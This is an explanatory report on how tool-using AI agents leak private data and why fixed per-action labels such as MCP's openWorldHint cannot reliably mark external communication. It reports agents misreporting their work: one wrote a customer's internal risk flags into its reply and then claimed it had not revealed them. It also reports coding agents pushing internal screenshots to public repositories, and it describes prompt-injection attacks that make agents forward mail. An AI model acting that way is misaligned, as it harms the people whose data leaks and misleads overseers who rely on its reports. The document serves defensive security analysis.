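# Why "external communication" cannot be labelled per action: data leaks from AI agents and the limits of egress control

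## How AI agents act, and how private data can leave them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. It may search a mailbox, edit a file, book a flight or post a message, often with little more than a goal from a person. Most useful agents need access to private data, so the people who deploy them want some control over where that data can go. They commonly attach a fixed permission label, such as "read-only" or "communicates externally", to each tool or action, and use it to determine whether the action runs freely, waits for approval or is blocked. It is hard to decide which actions to label as external, because whether data gets out can depend on who has access to a folder, what software later displays a piece of text, or who reads a log.

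### The agent loop

There is no settled definition of an agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, offers a working one: a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. The model at its centre only produces text, in word-sized or smaller pieces called tokens. It cannot open a file. A surrounding program, the harness, turns it into an agent by running a loop:

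1. The harness gives the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs (for an email tool, the recipients, the subject and the body).
3. Ordinary software runs the request, using whatever accounts and passwords the user or the company has supplied.
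4. The harness adds the result to the text so far and hands everything back to the model, which writes another tool call or a final answer.

A tool is any software that the model can call in this way. The context is all the text the model receives at a given step, and it grows with each pass through the loop. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) ran agents through office and customer-service tasks whose average length ranged from about 5 to 63 turns. They deliberately left irrelevant material in the test systems, as there would be in a real code repository or database. What ended up in the context depended on which tools the agent chose to call.

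The model affects the world only through step 3, so the natural place for a control is between steps 2 and 3. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces through which an agent reaches files, commands, the network and stored state. A permission label applies at this boundary, before the action runs.

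A trust boundary separates the parties allowed to see a given piece of data from everyone else. It depends on the data, not the machine, so a salary file has a narrower boundary than the staff handbook even if both are on the same drive. Egress is data leaving a system, whether or not that is permitted. An agent that emails an invoice to a customer as part of its job causes egress. Exfiltration is egress of private data to a party not allowed to have it. External communication is any effect of an action that someone outside the trust boundary can observe, which includes much more than sending messages.

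### Prompt injection

Much of what enters the context comes from people other than the user: emails, web pages, documents, comments on code. Prompt injection is text in such material that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, separates it from jailbreaking, in which the person at the keyboard tries to get forbidden output from the model. With prompt injection the user is usually the victim. (Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term in 2022.)

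*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 piece by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security staff against treating the two attacks as alike. In its example of prompt injection, a recruiter has a model score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. In SQL injection, an older attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database engine never treats the text as a command. A current language model has no equivalent way to keep instructions separate from other text, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

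Developers tag each part of the context by source, such as the user's words or a tool's output, and train models to give these parts different weight. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking from the style of a passage, even when its tag marks a different source.

Could better training fix this completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that for models of the present design it could not. Such a model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, using the same table whatever the source. The word "send" in the user's request and the word "send" in a stranger's email start out identical. Now suppose an ideal observer sees one internal representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text,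 with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap at all). At TV = 0.9 the best possible guesser is still wrong 5% of the time, and the error falls to zero only when there is no overlap. Pant and colleagues add two further steps. Untrusted text feeds into the same internal computation that decides on tool calls, and training can cover only finitely many of the endless ways to encode the same content. They conclude that no defence working solely inside that shared computation can guarantee that the mere form of untrusted text will never change what the model authorises.

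The overlap is the step that most needs scrutiny. It plainly exists for the raw word vectors. But a model acts on later representations that also take in the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in those representations without proving it. Their result is also about guarantees, so it is compatible with a model that errs very rarely.

It also does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or systems in which software outside the model authorises the tool calls. A research method called *ASIDE* (2025) goes part of the way towards separate encoding. It applies a fixed rotation to the vector of every token that arrives as data, so that the same word is represented differently as data than as an instruction. This requires the surrounding software to identify text as instructions or data when it arrives. An email client can do this by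 treating all mail as data. It is harder for a coding agent, because its user often wants it to follow instructions that it finds along the way, for example in a project's documentation.

Measured attack success rates are well above zero. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which many real attackers cannot. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports an average success rate across its models of 19.6% when a language model judges the outcome and 15.4% when a heuristic check does. It used different attacks and models from the competition, so comparing the two results does not show a trend. Even the lowest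 rate is concerning, because an attacker can try many times. Attempts are not quite independent, but if they were, a 0.5% chance per attempt would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts, and sending that many emails costs little.

### The confused deputy

An agent in this position faces a problem known in computer security since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It would also write debugging output to any file a user named. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite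 the billing records.

The user had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did. Hardy blamed the fact that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use for a given write. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. The same action became dangerous later, when the company gave the compiler its extra permission.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could only give one they had. An agent with access to a mailbox and a stranger's email in its context is in much the same position as the compiler, because it uses the user's authority to do what the stranger wants. David C thinks the agent's position is worse, because programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy,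 whereas a model is "inherently confusable" and nothing in its context reliably shows whose wishes a tool call serves. The practical advice is to plan for, and limit, the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known way of limiting it is a rule of thumb that Willison published in June 2025. An attacker can easily steal data, on this account, from an agent that combines

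- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model, and
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

Willison named the combination the "lethal trifecta". The people who set up an agent can use the idea as a safeguard by making sure that the agent never has all three. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email agent that receives a message with hidden instructions to collect sensitive mail and forward it to the sender. The deployer can have the agent process mail only from trusted senders, narrow the part of the inbox it can read, or allow outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Each restriction reduces the risk but makes the agent less useful.

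The three restrictions do not limit an agent equally, however. An email agent that is not allowed to read private mail, or mail from strangers, loses most of its purpose, so keeping the first two properties and restricting the third is more attractive. Willison lists well over a dozen published attacks on commercial products and observes that the vendors usually responded by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave.

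That requires somebody to divide the agent's actions into those that communicate externally and those that do not. Permission schemes such as tool annotations and the "Rule of Two" rely on the same division. If an action that communicates externally is misclassified, the agent has all three properties while its operators believe it has two. Willison's remarks suggest that this will happen often, because the ways for a tool to pass data out are "almost limitless" and include loading an image or giving the user a link to click. A single tool can also supply the whole trifecta, as did a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, which could read public reports that any stranger might file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

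### Leaks without an attacker

The trifecta is about theft, but private data also leaks when nobody is trying to take it. Glow's *PixelLeak* (September 2026) describes a large case in which developers asked coding agents to change how a screen looked and to attach before-and-after screenshots for review. GitHub accepts such images through its web page, but the agents were using a text-only interface that couldn't attach them. So they put the screenshots in public repositories, where the reviewers and anyone else could see them. Glow counted more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, and *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that they included billing records. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents had adopted the workaround as a standing procedure within a week.

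Glow sells security software, so it has an interest in the finding, but it did reproduce the behaviour in its own laboratory. In the reasoning Glow published, the agent explains at length why reviewers could not see images in a private repository, but does not mention who else could see them in a public one. In 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so an audit of the company's GitHub organisation would have missed them.

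Baek and colleagues, in a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, suggest how common such mistakes are in routine work. They gave three models 12 routine tasks with no attacker present, with ten runs per task in each of two separately built test environments. The share of runs in which an agent did everything correctly and also handled all the data safely ranged from 15% to 58%, depending on the model, the environment and the set of tasks. This measure is strict, because failing one of 5 to 15 criteria fails the whole run, and the agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria. But doing a task correctly did not ensure that an agent handled data safely. When a pushy customer asked about a late delivery in the Singapore institute's environment, two of the three models met every correctness criterion in every run and broke at least one safety criterion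 in every run. An agent's own report of what it disclosed is also evidently weak evidence. In a refund case, an agent noted that the customer must not learn of the internal risk flags on the account, wrote the flags into its reply, and then reported that it had not revealed them.

Some of these are failures of "audience awareness", in which the agent shows the wrong people information that may be harmless to share with the right ones. One task required the agent to send a meeting recap to five attendees, two of them from another firm, and to send only the three colleagues a separate note about possibly suing that firm. Both messages go out through the same email tool. Another task had the agent enter a flight booking in a calendar that other users could see.

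An accident of this kind needs no untrusted content, so keeping strangers' text away from the agent does not prevent it. Only two of Willison's three properties still matter, private data and external communication, and the agent usually needs the private data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore requires blocking any prohibited flow of data, whether an attack or an accident causes it. To do that, the controlling software has to recognise the flow when the agent requests it, using only the name of a tool and a few inputs. A request to add a calendar entry can look the same whether one person or the whole company can read the calendar, so the software may be unable to tell from the request alone whether the action communicates externally.

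## What permission labels say about an action

A permission label is a description of an action that someone writes in advance. The harness checks the label before the action runs, instead of working out what the action would do this time. This takes little compute and gives predictable results, but the label can only reflect what its writer knew.

Developers attach labels at three levels:

- **A tool.** Every use of an email tool gets the same treatment, whoever the recipient is.
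- **A single call, with its inputs.** The agent may email colleagues freely but needs approval for any other address. Coding agents' lists of "safe" commands, like the one at fault in the 2025 vulnerability CVE-2025-55284, work roughly at this level.
- **A whole session**, meaning everything that happens from a fresh context onwards. Whether the agent may send an email can then depend on what it has already read.

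Only a rule that covers the whole session can take into account that the agent opened a salary file ten minutes ago. Even a session rule can't account for a calendar's sharing settings unless someone has set up the software to check them.

### The Model Context Protocol's four hints

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A server offers the tools, and a client inside the agent's harness connects to it. The server can send four true-or-false annotations along with each tool's name and description. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification defines these annotations as follows. The last column gives the maintainers' examples of how a client might respond.

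| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible client behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | true | Warn before running |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
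| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | true | Check the output for untrusted content; flag a crossed trust boundary |

The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A client should assume that a tool without annotations changes things, perhaps destructively, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and reaches the outside world.

Nothing guarantees that a hint is true. Under the current revision of the specification, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). This rule was a compromise. When the hints were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026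 post by the protocol's maintainers, recounts the argument and adds that most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

None of the four hints indicates whether data can leave. A tool that fetches a web page modifies nothing, so its author can correctly mark it read-only, yet the website receives whatever address the agent requests. Every tool receives the inputs the model writes, and the server's operator can read them. The specification therefore recommends that clients show users those inputs before a call, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration".

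The closest hint is openWorldHint, but it doesn't distinguish data going out from data coming in. The maintainers mostly discuss it as a warning about incoming data, and they advise treating anything external as a possible source of untrusted content.

### What counts as an open world

The specification gives web search as an example of an open world and a memory tool as an example of a closed one. Most business software falls between the two.

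Outreach, which makes software for sales teams, sets openWorldHint to true on all its tools. Its *Tool Annotations* explains that they reach Outreach's own backend, so none of them operates in a closed local environment. *Annotations & input examples*, a guide for people who write MCP servers from the website framework Nuxt, sets the hint to false in all its suggested annotations for tools that create, update or delete records. One example is a tool that deletes a user account, with a comment that it does not interact with external systems.

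Both choices are defensible. Outreach counts everything beyond the MCP server as external. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts only services "beyond the server's direct control", such as email and social media, which would make a company's own database part of the closed world. The documentation for Model Context Protocol's C# library applies a third test, whether the tool can interact with an "unpredictable or dynamic" set of entities. Outreach's backend probably isn't external by that test either. The maintainers acknowledge that the meaning of "external" depends on the deployment. The boundary may be a single computer for one server and a whole company's network for another.

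The disagreement matters once software acts on the label. The maintainers suggest, as one rule, blocking open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. Under Outreach's labels, an agent that had read one confidential customer record could not read a second. Under Nuxt's labels, it could keep creating records. If an outside contractor can view those records, private data has crossed the trust boundary through a tool marked closed-world.

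### Hints and guarantees

The maintainers do not present annotations as a security barrier. An annotation is fixed text in a tool's definition, so it cannot make a model resist injected instructions. A malicious server can also label a tool read-only when the tool deletes files. In addition, each annotation describes only one tool, but whether a tool for searching email is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do in that session. Users often combine tools from several servers whose authors know nothing of each other.

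The maintainers say that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot exfiltrate data should get it from network controls or sandboxing (running the tool in an isolated environment). For new annotations, they propose asking whether each one is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation's value depends on it being true, it is a contract, and some other part of the system has to enforce it. A label meaning "this tool cannot send data out" looks like a contract on that test.

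Many developers want a richer vocabulary all the same. In April 2026 the protocol's contributors set up an interest group to consider six separate proposals, and Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists the main ones, all drafts. Two bear directly on egress:

- *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, from staff at GitHub and OpenAI, would label the data as well as the tool. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft, writing as kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, submitted trial code that lets a server declare what kind of sensitive data is involved (health, financial, passwords and so on) and where a tool's inputs and outputs go.
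- *Tool Resolution* would let a client check with the server before a particular call, so that a tool which sometimes reads and sometimes writes could have a different label each time.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes making labels compulsory. Software could then stop data tagged private from reaching any tool tagged as writing externally, and prompt the user when a server cannot determine whether data is personal.

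None of this is in the protocol yet. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol charter still listed the same four hints as the existing set. It was still an open question whether to add annotations that change between calls or annotations on a tool's responses.

The proposals would fill a gap, because a client can't keep private data away from open-world tools if nothing marks the data as private. The most promising proposal for shared resources is to check each call, since a calendar server could look up who can open the calendar at that moment. The check would still depend on the server reporting access truthfully and being able to identify every later reader, including people who receive a copy by some other route.

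### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a rule that applies to the session instead of the tool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) holds that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can "change state or communicate externally"

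An agent that needs all three should not run without a person to approve its actions or some other reliable check. Meta drew on Willison's lethal trifecta and on a similarly named policy for developers of the Chromium browser. The most important difference from the trifecta is in [C], because Willison counted only external communication.

Under the wider wording, a developer does not have to make the difficult judgement of who can open a saved file, because saving it changes state whether the folder is private or open to the whole company. The same applies when an agent adds an entry to a shared calendar, or when coding agents put screenshots in public repositories.

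Web requests are easier to miss because fetching a page looks like reading, and "change state" does not obviously cover it. Fetching does count as communicating externally, and Meta treats it that way. Its example travel assistant can visit only addresses that trusted sources returned, not addresses that the agent constructed. But developers have to recognise a fetch as communication, and Meta's own example shows how easily they can overlook what a request sends. It lists the assistant's web searches under [A], as a source of untrusted input, although each query also sends text to the search company.

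The other difficulty is that [C] covers most of what makes an agent useful, such as booking, editing, filing and replying. Developers who keep [C] have to give up untrusted input or private data, or have a person approve the agent's actions. The internal coding agent in Meta's example gives up untrusted input by filtering everything it reads by author. A security practitioner, in a commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, doubts that this is feasible for code, since most code changes carry no signature proving who made them. Meta expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background tasks where nobody is available to approve actions.

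The same commentary raises the question of whether "change state" includes the agent's own state, such as notes it keeps between sessions. If so, nearly every agent with a memory has the third property. If not, private data the agent notes down in one session may turn up in a later session where it can communicate externally.

A session's properties can change as it runs. Meta describes an agent that starts by browsing the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This is more flexible than a fixed label on each tool, but the harness can turn off all communication only if its developers have identified every way the agent can communicate.

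Meta makes clear that the rule also does not address accidents. An agent that works only on its own company's code and posts screenshots of that code to a public repository has two properties, [B] and [C], so it complies with the rule even though it leaks the data.

### The case for labels

The best argument for labels is that they can require a person's approval for many risky actions that now run without it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired 269 destructive tools from servers in the official MCP registry with each of 25 open-source applications that can run them. Its definition of "destructive" included sending messages as well as deleting data, moving money and running arbitrary commands. In 60.7% of the pairs, the default settings did not require a person's approval.

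If every application asked for approval unless the server had marked the tool read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. Much of the improvement would come from treating unlabelled tools as destructive by default, not from labels written by server authors. By the study's estimate, 70% of all destructive tools on these servers have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive annotation, and the new rule would require approval for them.

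The drawback is that users would see many more prompts. Among tools that an automatic search had flagged as potentially destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user has to approve the call would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Yao and colleagues measured whether someone had to approve a call, not whether that person read the request. People who see a prompt for nearly everything may well stop reading them.

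Few applications currently use the labels. Yao and colleagues also examined 16 software kits for building agents, bringing their total to 41 products, and in 39 of them marking a tool destructive did not change the default behaviour. One exception was Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the labels to decide whether to ask the user before running a tool. It runs a tool without asking if the server has marked it read-only and not destructive, even if the tool is also open-world. A tool that fetches web pages can therefore run without the user being asked.

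Labels are most useful when the people relying on them already trust the server. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* explains how an administrator can block every call to a tool that lacks a read-only annotation. The access-control system enforces this outside the model, so an injected instruction cannot bypass it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* says labels on a company's in-house tools are likely to be trustworthy, but that an open market would need something more, such as certification. Google's policy protects resources from changes, but an agent restricted to read-only tools can still read confidential data and pass it on in its next request.

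### How often labels match behaviour

Around half of tools, possibly more, have no labels to check. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, picked 400 locally installed servers at random and got 195 to start. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations, compared with 41.5% of tools in a hand-picked set of better-known servers. Every server that had tools annotated either all of them or none.

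Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, surveyed 98,291 tools on servers reachable over the internet. Only 26.0% had no annotations, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, 47.2% of the remaining tools had no annotations. Annotations may be even less common in code outside the registry's running servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found them on 325 of 1,856 tools in source code, or about 18%.

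The largest study of accuracy covers tools' written descriptions, not their hints. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 17,030 tools and found mismatches in 1,907 (11.2%). Most commonly, the description overstated what the code could do. About a quarter of the mismatched tools, some 470, had side effects that the description left out, such as sending data to outside parties, changing files or settings, or using a lot of computing resources. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also stores each city the user asks about and reports the query to an analytics service.

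The true rate of mismatches is probably somewhat higher. Shi and colleagues checked 400 results by hand and found that 8 of the 200 reported mismatches were false alarms and 5 of the 200 descriptions that had passed were wrong. Far more descriptions passed than failed, so applying those error rates to the whole set gives a rate of about 13%, although an estimate based on five errors is rough. Inaccurate descriptions are one reason *ACaM* (2026), a method for mapping what an agent can do, does not rely on the declarations supplied with tools.

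Yao and colleagues come closer to testing the hints. The 5.4% of pairs that would still run without approval involve destructive tools whose servers mark them read-only or non-destructive and do not prompt for confirmation themselves. Including destructive tools that the automatic search missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 products. The language models that classified the tools also counted a few reversible actions as destructive, which inflates the figure somewhat.

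None of these studies tests openWorldHint against what tools do, and reading the code would often not be enough to check the label. A researcher can see from the code that a tool deletes a file, but code that saves a file to a folder is the same whether the folder is private or shared with the company's suppliers.

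## Why external communication depends on the environment

Saving a file is not a special case. The same difficulty affects calendar entries, web requests, log messages and much else that an office agent does, and it follows from a short argument:

1. An action communicates externally if someone outside the trust boundary can observe a difference it makes.
2. The environment determines who can observe that difference. It includes sharing settings, other software, the network, logs and other users.
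3. A per-action label is fixed text, and its author writes it without knowing the environment.

The label must therefore be wrong in some environments, unless it assumes the worst almost everywhere.

Premise 1 is deliberately broad. A supplier who notices that a meeting has vanished from a shared calendar has observed a difference, even though nobody sent the supplier anything. A narrower test that counted only actions visibly containing private data, such as an email with a salary figure in it, might be enough if the agent only leaked data by mistake. But under prompt injection, an attacker's text can make the agent's choice of action depend on what the agent has read. Anyone who can see which action the agent took may then learn something about what it read, even if the action looks harmless.

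Premise 2 has exceptions. An email to a stranger's address goes outside in practically every environment, so a developer can safely label that call external, because the input is the outsider's own address. Most inputs are less informative. The agent supplies the address of a mailing list, the path of a folder or the name of a chat channel, and someone else maintains the list of people who have access. Even a label based on the call's inputs can't reflect who is on that list.

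### Reader sets

The argument becomes exact with a little notation. Let A(d) be the set of parties allowed to read a piece of data d. Let R(a, E) be the set of parties that an action a reaches in an environment E, meaning everyone who can observe a difference that the action makes there. For that data, the action is external when

R(a, E) ⊄ A(d)

that is, when it reaches at least one party who is not allowed to read the data. A permission label is L(a), which depends on the action alone.

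Suppose that the action reaches only permitted readers in environment E₁ but reaches someone else in E₂. The correct label is "internal" in E₁ and "external" in E₂, but L(a) has the same value in both, so it is wrong in one of them. A more careful or more honest author would not fix this, because the author may already know everything about the tool and still lack the necessary information about E.

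L(a) doesn't depend on d either, so it assigns the same label to saving the staff handbook to a company-wide folder and saving the salary file there.

The idea of marking data with its permitted readers comes from research on information-flow control. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) wanted to let people share information with programs they distrust and still control how those programs pass it on. Policy determines who may read something, so the permitted readers can change even when the software stays the same. A US government guide, Gligor's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), gives an example. If the policy is to keep two programs completely separate, any path from one to the other is a forbidden channel. The same path may be legitimate if the policy instead ranks the programs by security level and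 permits messages to the higher one.

Suppose an agent saves a summary of salaries that only the eight members of a finance team, including the agent's user, may read. In each row of the table, the agent calls the same tool with the same folder name and text.

| Environment | Who can read the file | External? | A fixed label of "internal" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private disk | The user | No | Right |
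| A folder that syncs to the finance team's computers | The eight team members | No | Right |
| A public code repository | Anyone | Yes | Wrong |
| The team's folder, which a colleague opens to an outside auditor a week later | The team for a week, then the auditor as well | No at first, then yes | Right for a week, then wrong |

Always labelling an action "external" would be wrong in environments where it is internal. The row for the synced folder also assumes that the company running the sync service either is allowed to read the file or cannot read it. Otherwise, the action in that row is external too.

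In the auditor's case, the label becomes false after the action. When the agent saved the file, even a perfect check of the folder's settings would have found only the eight permitted readers. Information-flow control can check recipients at run time. This would catch the public repository, but it would miss the auditor unless the check ran again when the colleague changed the settings.

Saving the file and sharing the folder disclose the salaries only in combination. Treating the sharing as the external action is reasonable if the colleague knew what was in the folder, but the colleague may have shared it because of another document, unaware that an agent had put salaries there. Had the colleague shared the folder before the agent saved the file, saving would have been the external action, and the auditor would have ended up reading the same file.

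### Noninterference

"Observe a difference" has had an exact meaning in computer security since *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined noninterference. The paper models a computer system as a machine with users, commands and states. One function gives the new state after a user issues a command, and another gives what each user sees in each state.

Take any sequence of commands w, and write see(u, w) for what user u sees at the end of it. Then delete every command in w that came from some group of users G, and write w∖G for the shorter sequence that remains. The group G does not interfere with u if

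see(u, w) = see(u, w∖G) for every possible sequence w.

In other words, u always sees what u would have seen if G had never touched the machine. For private data, this means that outsiders observe the same things whatever the private inputs are. The definition can also be applied to commands instead of people, by deleting every use of a command. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at first. If the commands that create and change the file do not interfere with u, u will always get the answer that it does not exist, whatever other people have done with it.

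The reader set R(a, E) can now be defined precisely as the set of users for whom deleting a from at least one sequence of commands changes what they see. A command is only a name, and the machine's two functions determine what it does and who sees the result. Lecture slides from UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) illustrate this with a machine that stores one bit for each of two users, Heidi and Lucy. In one version, Heidi's commands to change her own bit also change Lucy's, so Heidi interferes with Lucy, while in the other version the same commands change only Heidi's bit and she does not interfere.

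The condition covers every sequence of commands, including those in which somebody later shares a folder. So if the system lets people share folders at all, saving the salary file interferes with the auditor from the start. Goguen and Meseguer added a conditional version to allow for changing permissions. In this version, a command may have an effect only after certain earlier events, such as an authorised user passing on a permission. They note that whether one user can interfere with another through a given operation "may vary with time".

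*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compares two systems. In one, any public output can occur alongside any confidential input, so the output reveals nothing about the input. In the other, each confidential input reappears as the next public output. Every run of the leaky system is also a possible run of the secure one. We therefore can't always tell from a single run, or a single tool call in a log, whether information leaked. We also need to know what outsiders would have seen if the private data had been different.

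Goguen and Meseguer assume that their model includes everything the system shows its users. They exclude what users learn outside the system and what users infer from data they are allowed to have. A proof of noninterference therefore applies only to the environment in the model, which may leave out a recently installed backup service.

Noninterference is also too strict a rule for most agents. For example, an agent that tells a customer when a refund will arrive has to let private records affect what an outsider sees. The concept is more useful for working out what a label such as "cannot communicate externally" would have to mean.

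### Combining components

Permission schemes such as tool annotations describe tools one at a time, but an agent with only internal tools is not necessarily internal itself. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough showed that components can each satisfy a strict mathematical definition of security while the system built from them does not. The definition, generalised noninterference, applies to systems whose behaviour is partly random. Roughly, it requires that the public outputs an outsider saw would still have been possible if the confidential inputs had been different.

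In McCullough's example, as McLean explains it, two components each accept confidential requests and answer every one. An outsider can send the first component a "cancel" message, which it passes on to the second. A component with no unanswered requests may tell the outsider that there was nothing to cancel, but does not have to. When a component works alone, this reply does not reveal whether there were any confidential requests, because the component may have already answered them all.

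If the two components are connected so that each one's answers become the other's requests, a single confidential request circulates forever. At any moment, one of the components has yet to answer it. If both report that there was nothing to cancel, the outsider can therefore be certain that nobody made a confidential request.

McLean also calculates the size of the leak. In this version an idle component sends the message half the time, and the components work so fast that neither leaks anything alone. Once they are connected, the outsider sees the following:

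| Which components report "nothing to cancel" | Without a confidential request | With a confidential request |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol, although the percentages in the table give a figure closer to 0.16. The leak is small, but each component had a capacity of zero before someone connected them.

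Feedback causes the problem. McLean shows that the property survives when one component feeds another and nothing comes back. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture to the same effect, and also found a way to combine components safely with feedback. The agent loop contains a lot of feedback, so one tool's output can affect what any other tool receives. A set of safe tools won't necessarily leak, but the developers can't rely on the theorem about systems without feedback to rule out a leak.

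Stricter properties do hold when systems are combined. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called "restrictiveness", which limits what a user can infer about sensitive information. McLean proposes a simpler property called "separability", which holds even when there is feedback between the systems but suits only systems in which public events cannot affect confidential ones. It therefore does not suit an agent that reads a stranger's email and files a private note about it.

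The difficulty also affects practical tools such as Jif, an extension of the Java programming language. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that two programs can each satisfy the version of noninterference that such tools enforce and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

A label is much weaker evidence than any of these properties, because a tool is usually marked closed-world on its author's judgement alone. If even a proof about each component does not guarantee that the whole system is secure, labelling each component does not guarantee it either.

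### Labelling for the worst case

One way to avoid false reassurance is to label an action external if any plausible environment would make it so. The Model Context Protocol's defaults already treat unlabelled tools this way. The approach is sound, and it may be the right choice for an agent with three tools and an operator who reads every prompt.

For a general office agent, though, nearly every action counts as external, including saving files, scheduling meetings and fetching pages, so the harness has to refuse most actions or ask a person to approve them. Judging by Yao and colleagues' estimates for destructive actions, many of those approval requests would be for harmless tools. Model Context Protocol's maintainers report that developers who build autonomous agents already regard confirmations as "friction" and rely on sandboxing instead.

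Designers of military computer systems faced a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed leaks. *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a policy that used "floating" labels instead of fixed ones on workstations where analysts handled material at several levels of secrecy. When the scheme was implemented correctly, the labels rose too far too fast, but labels that rose more slowly failed to block some leaks. The parallel is inexact because these labels were on information, not on actions. Gligor similarly warns that automated tools that search a system's code for forbidden flows will inevitably report some that are not really forbidden if they look only at the form of the code and ignore what the security policy means in that system.

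Worst-case labels also make rules such as the lethal trifecta less useful. If all of an agent's useful tools count as external, the agent always counts as able to communicate externally, and the operator can break the combination only by removing private data or untrusted content.

### Labelling for one deployment

If a company's administrator knows exactly who can open the finance folder, they can reasonably label "save file" as internal there. The label then applies to the action in that environment, so someone has to review it whenever the environment changes.

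Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993) developed a version of noninterference that makes this dependence explicit. It accounts for how components connect, and states what each one relies on from the others and what it guarantees in return. A label could likewise include a condition, such as that saving is internal as long as the folder has only these eight members. The condition would be of little use unless software or a person kept checking it.

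People may not notice that a label is no longer correct. A colleague who opens a folder to an auditor, or adds a contractor to a mailing list, has no reason to know that an agent's permissions depended on the old settings. Labels written for one deployment can also end up in another. An author who tests a tool inside one company may correctly mark it closed-world, but the server will then send the same annotation to customers whose folders have different readers.

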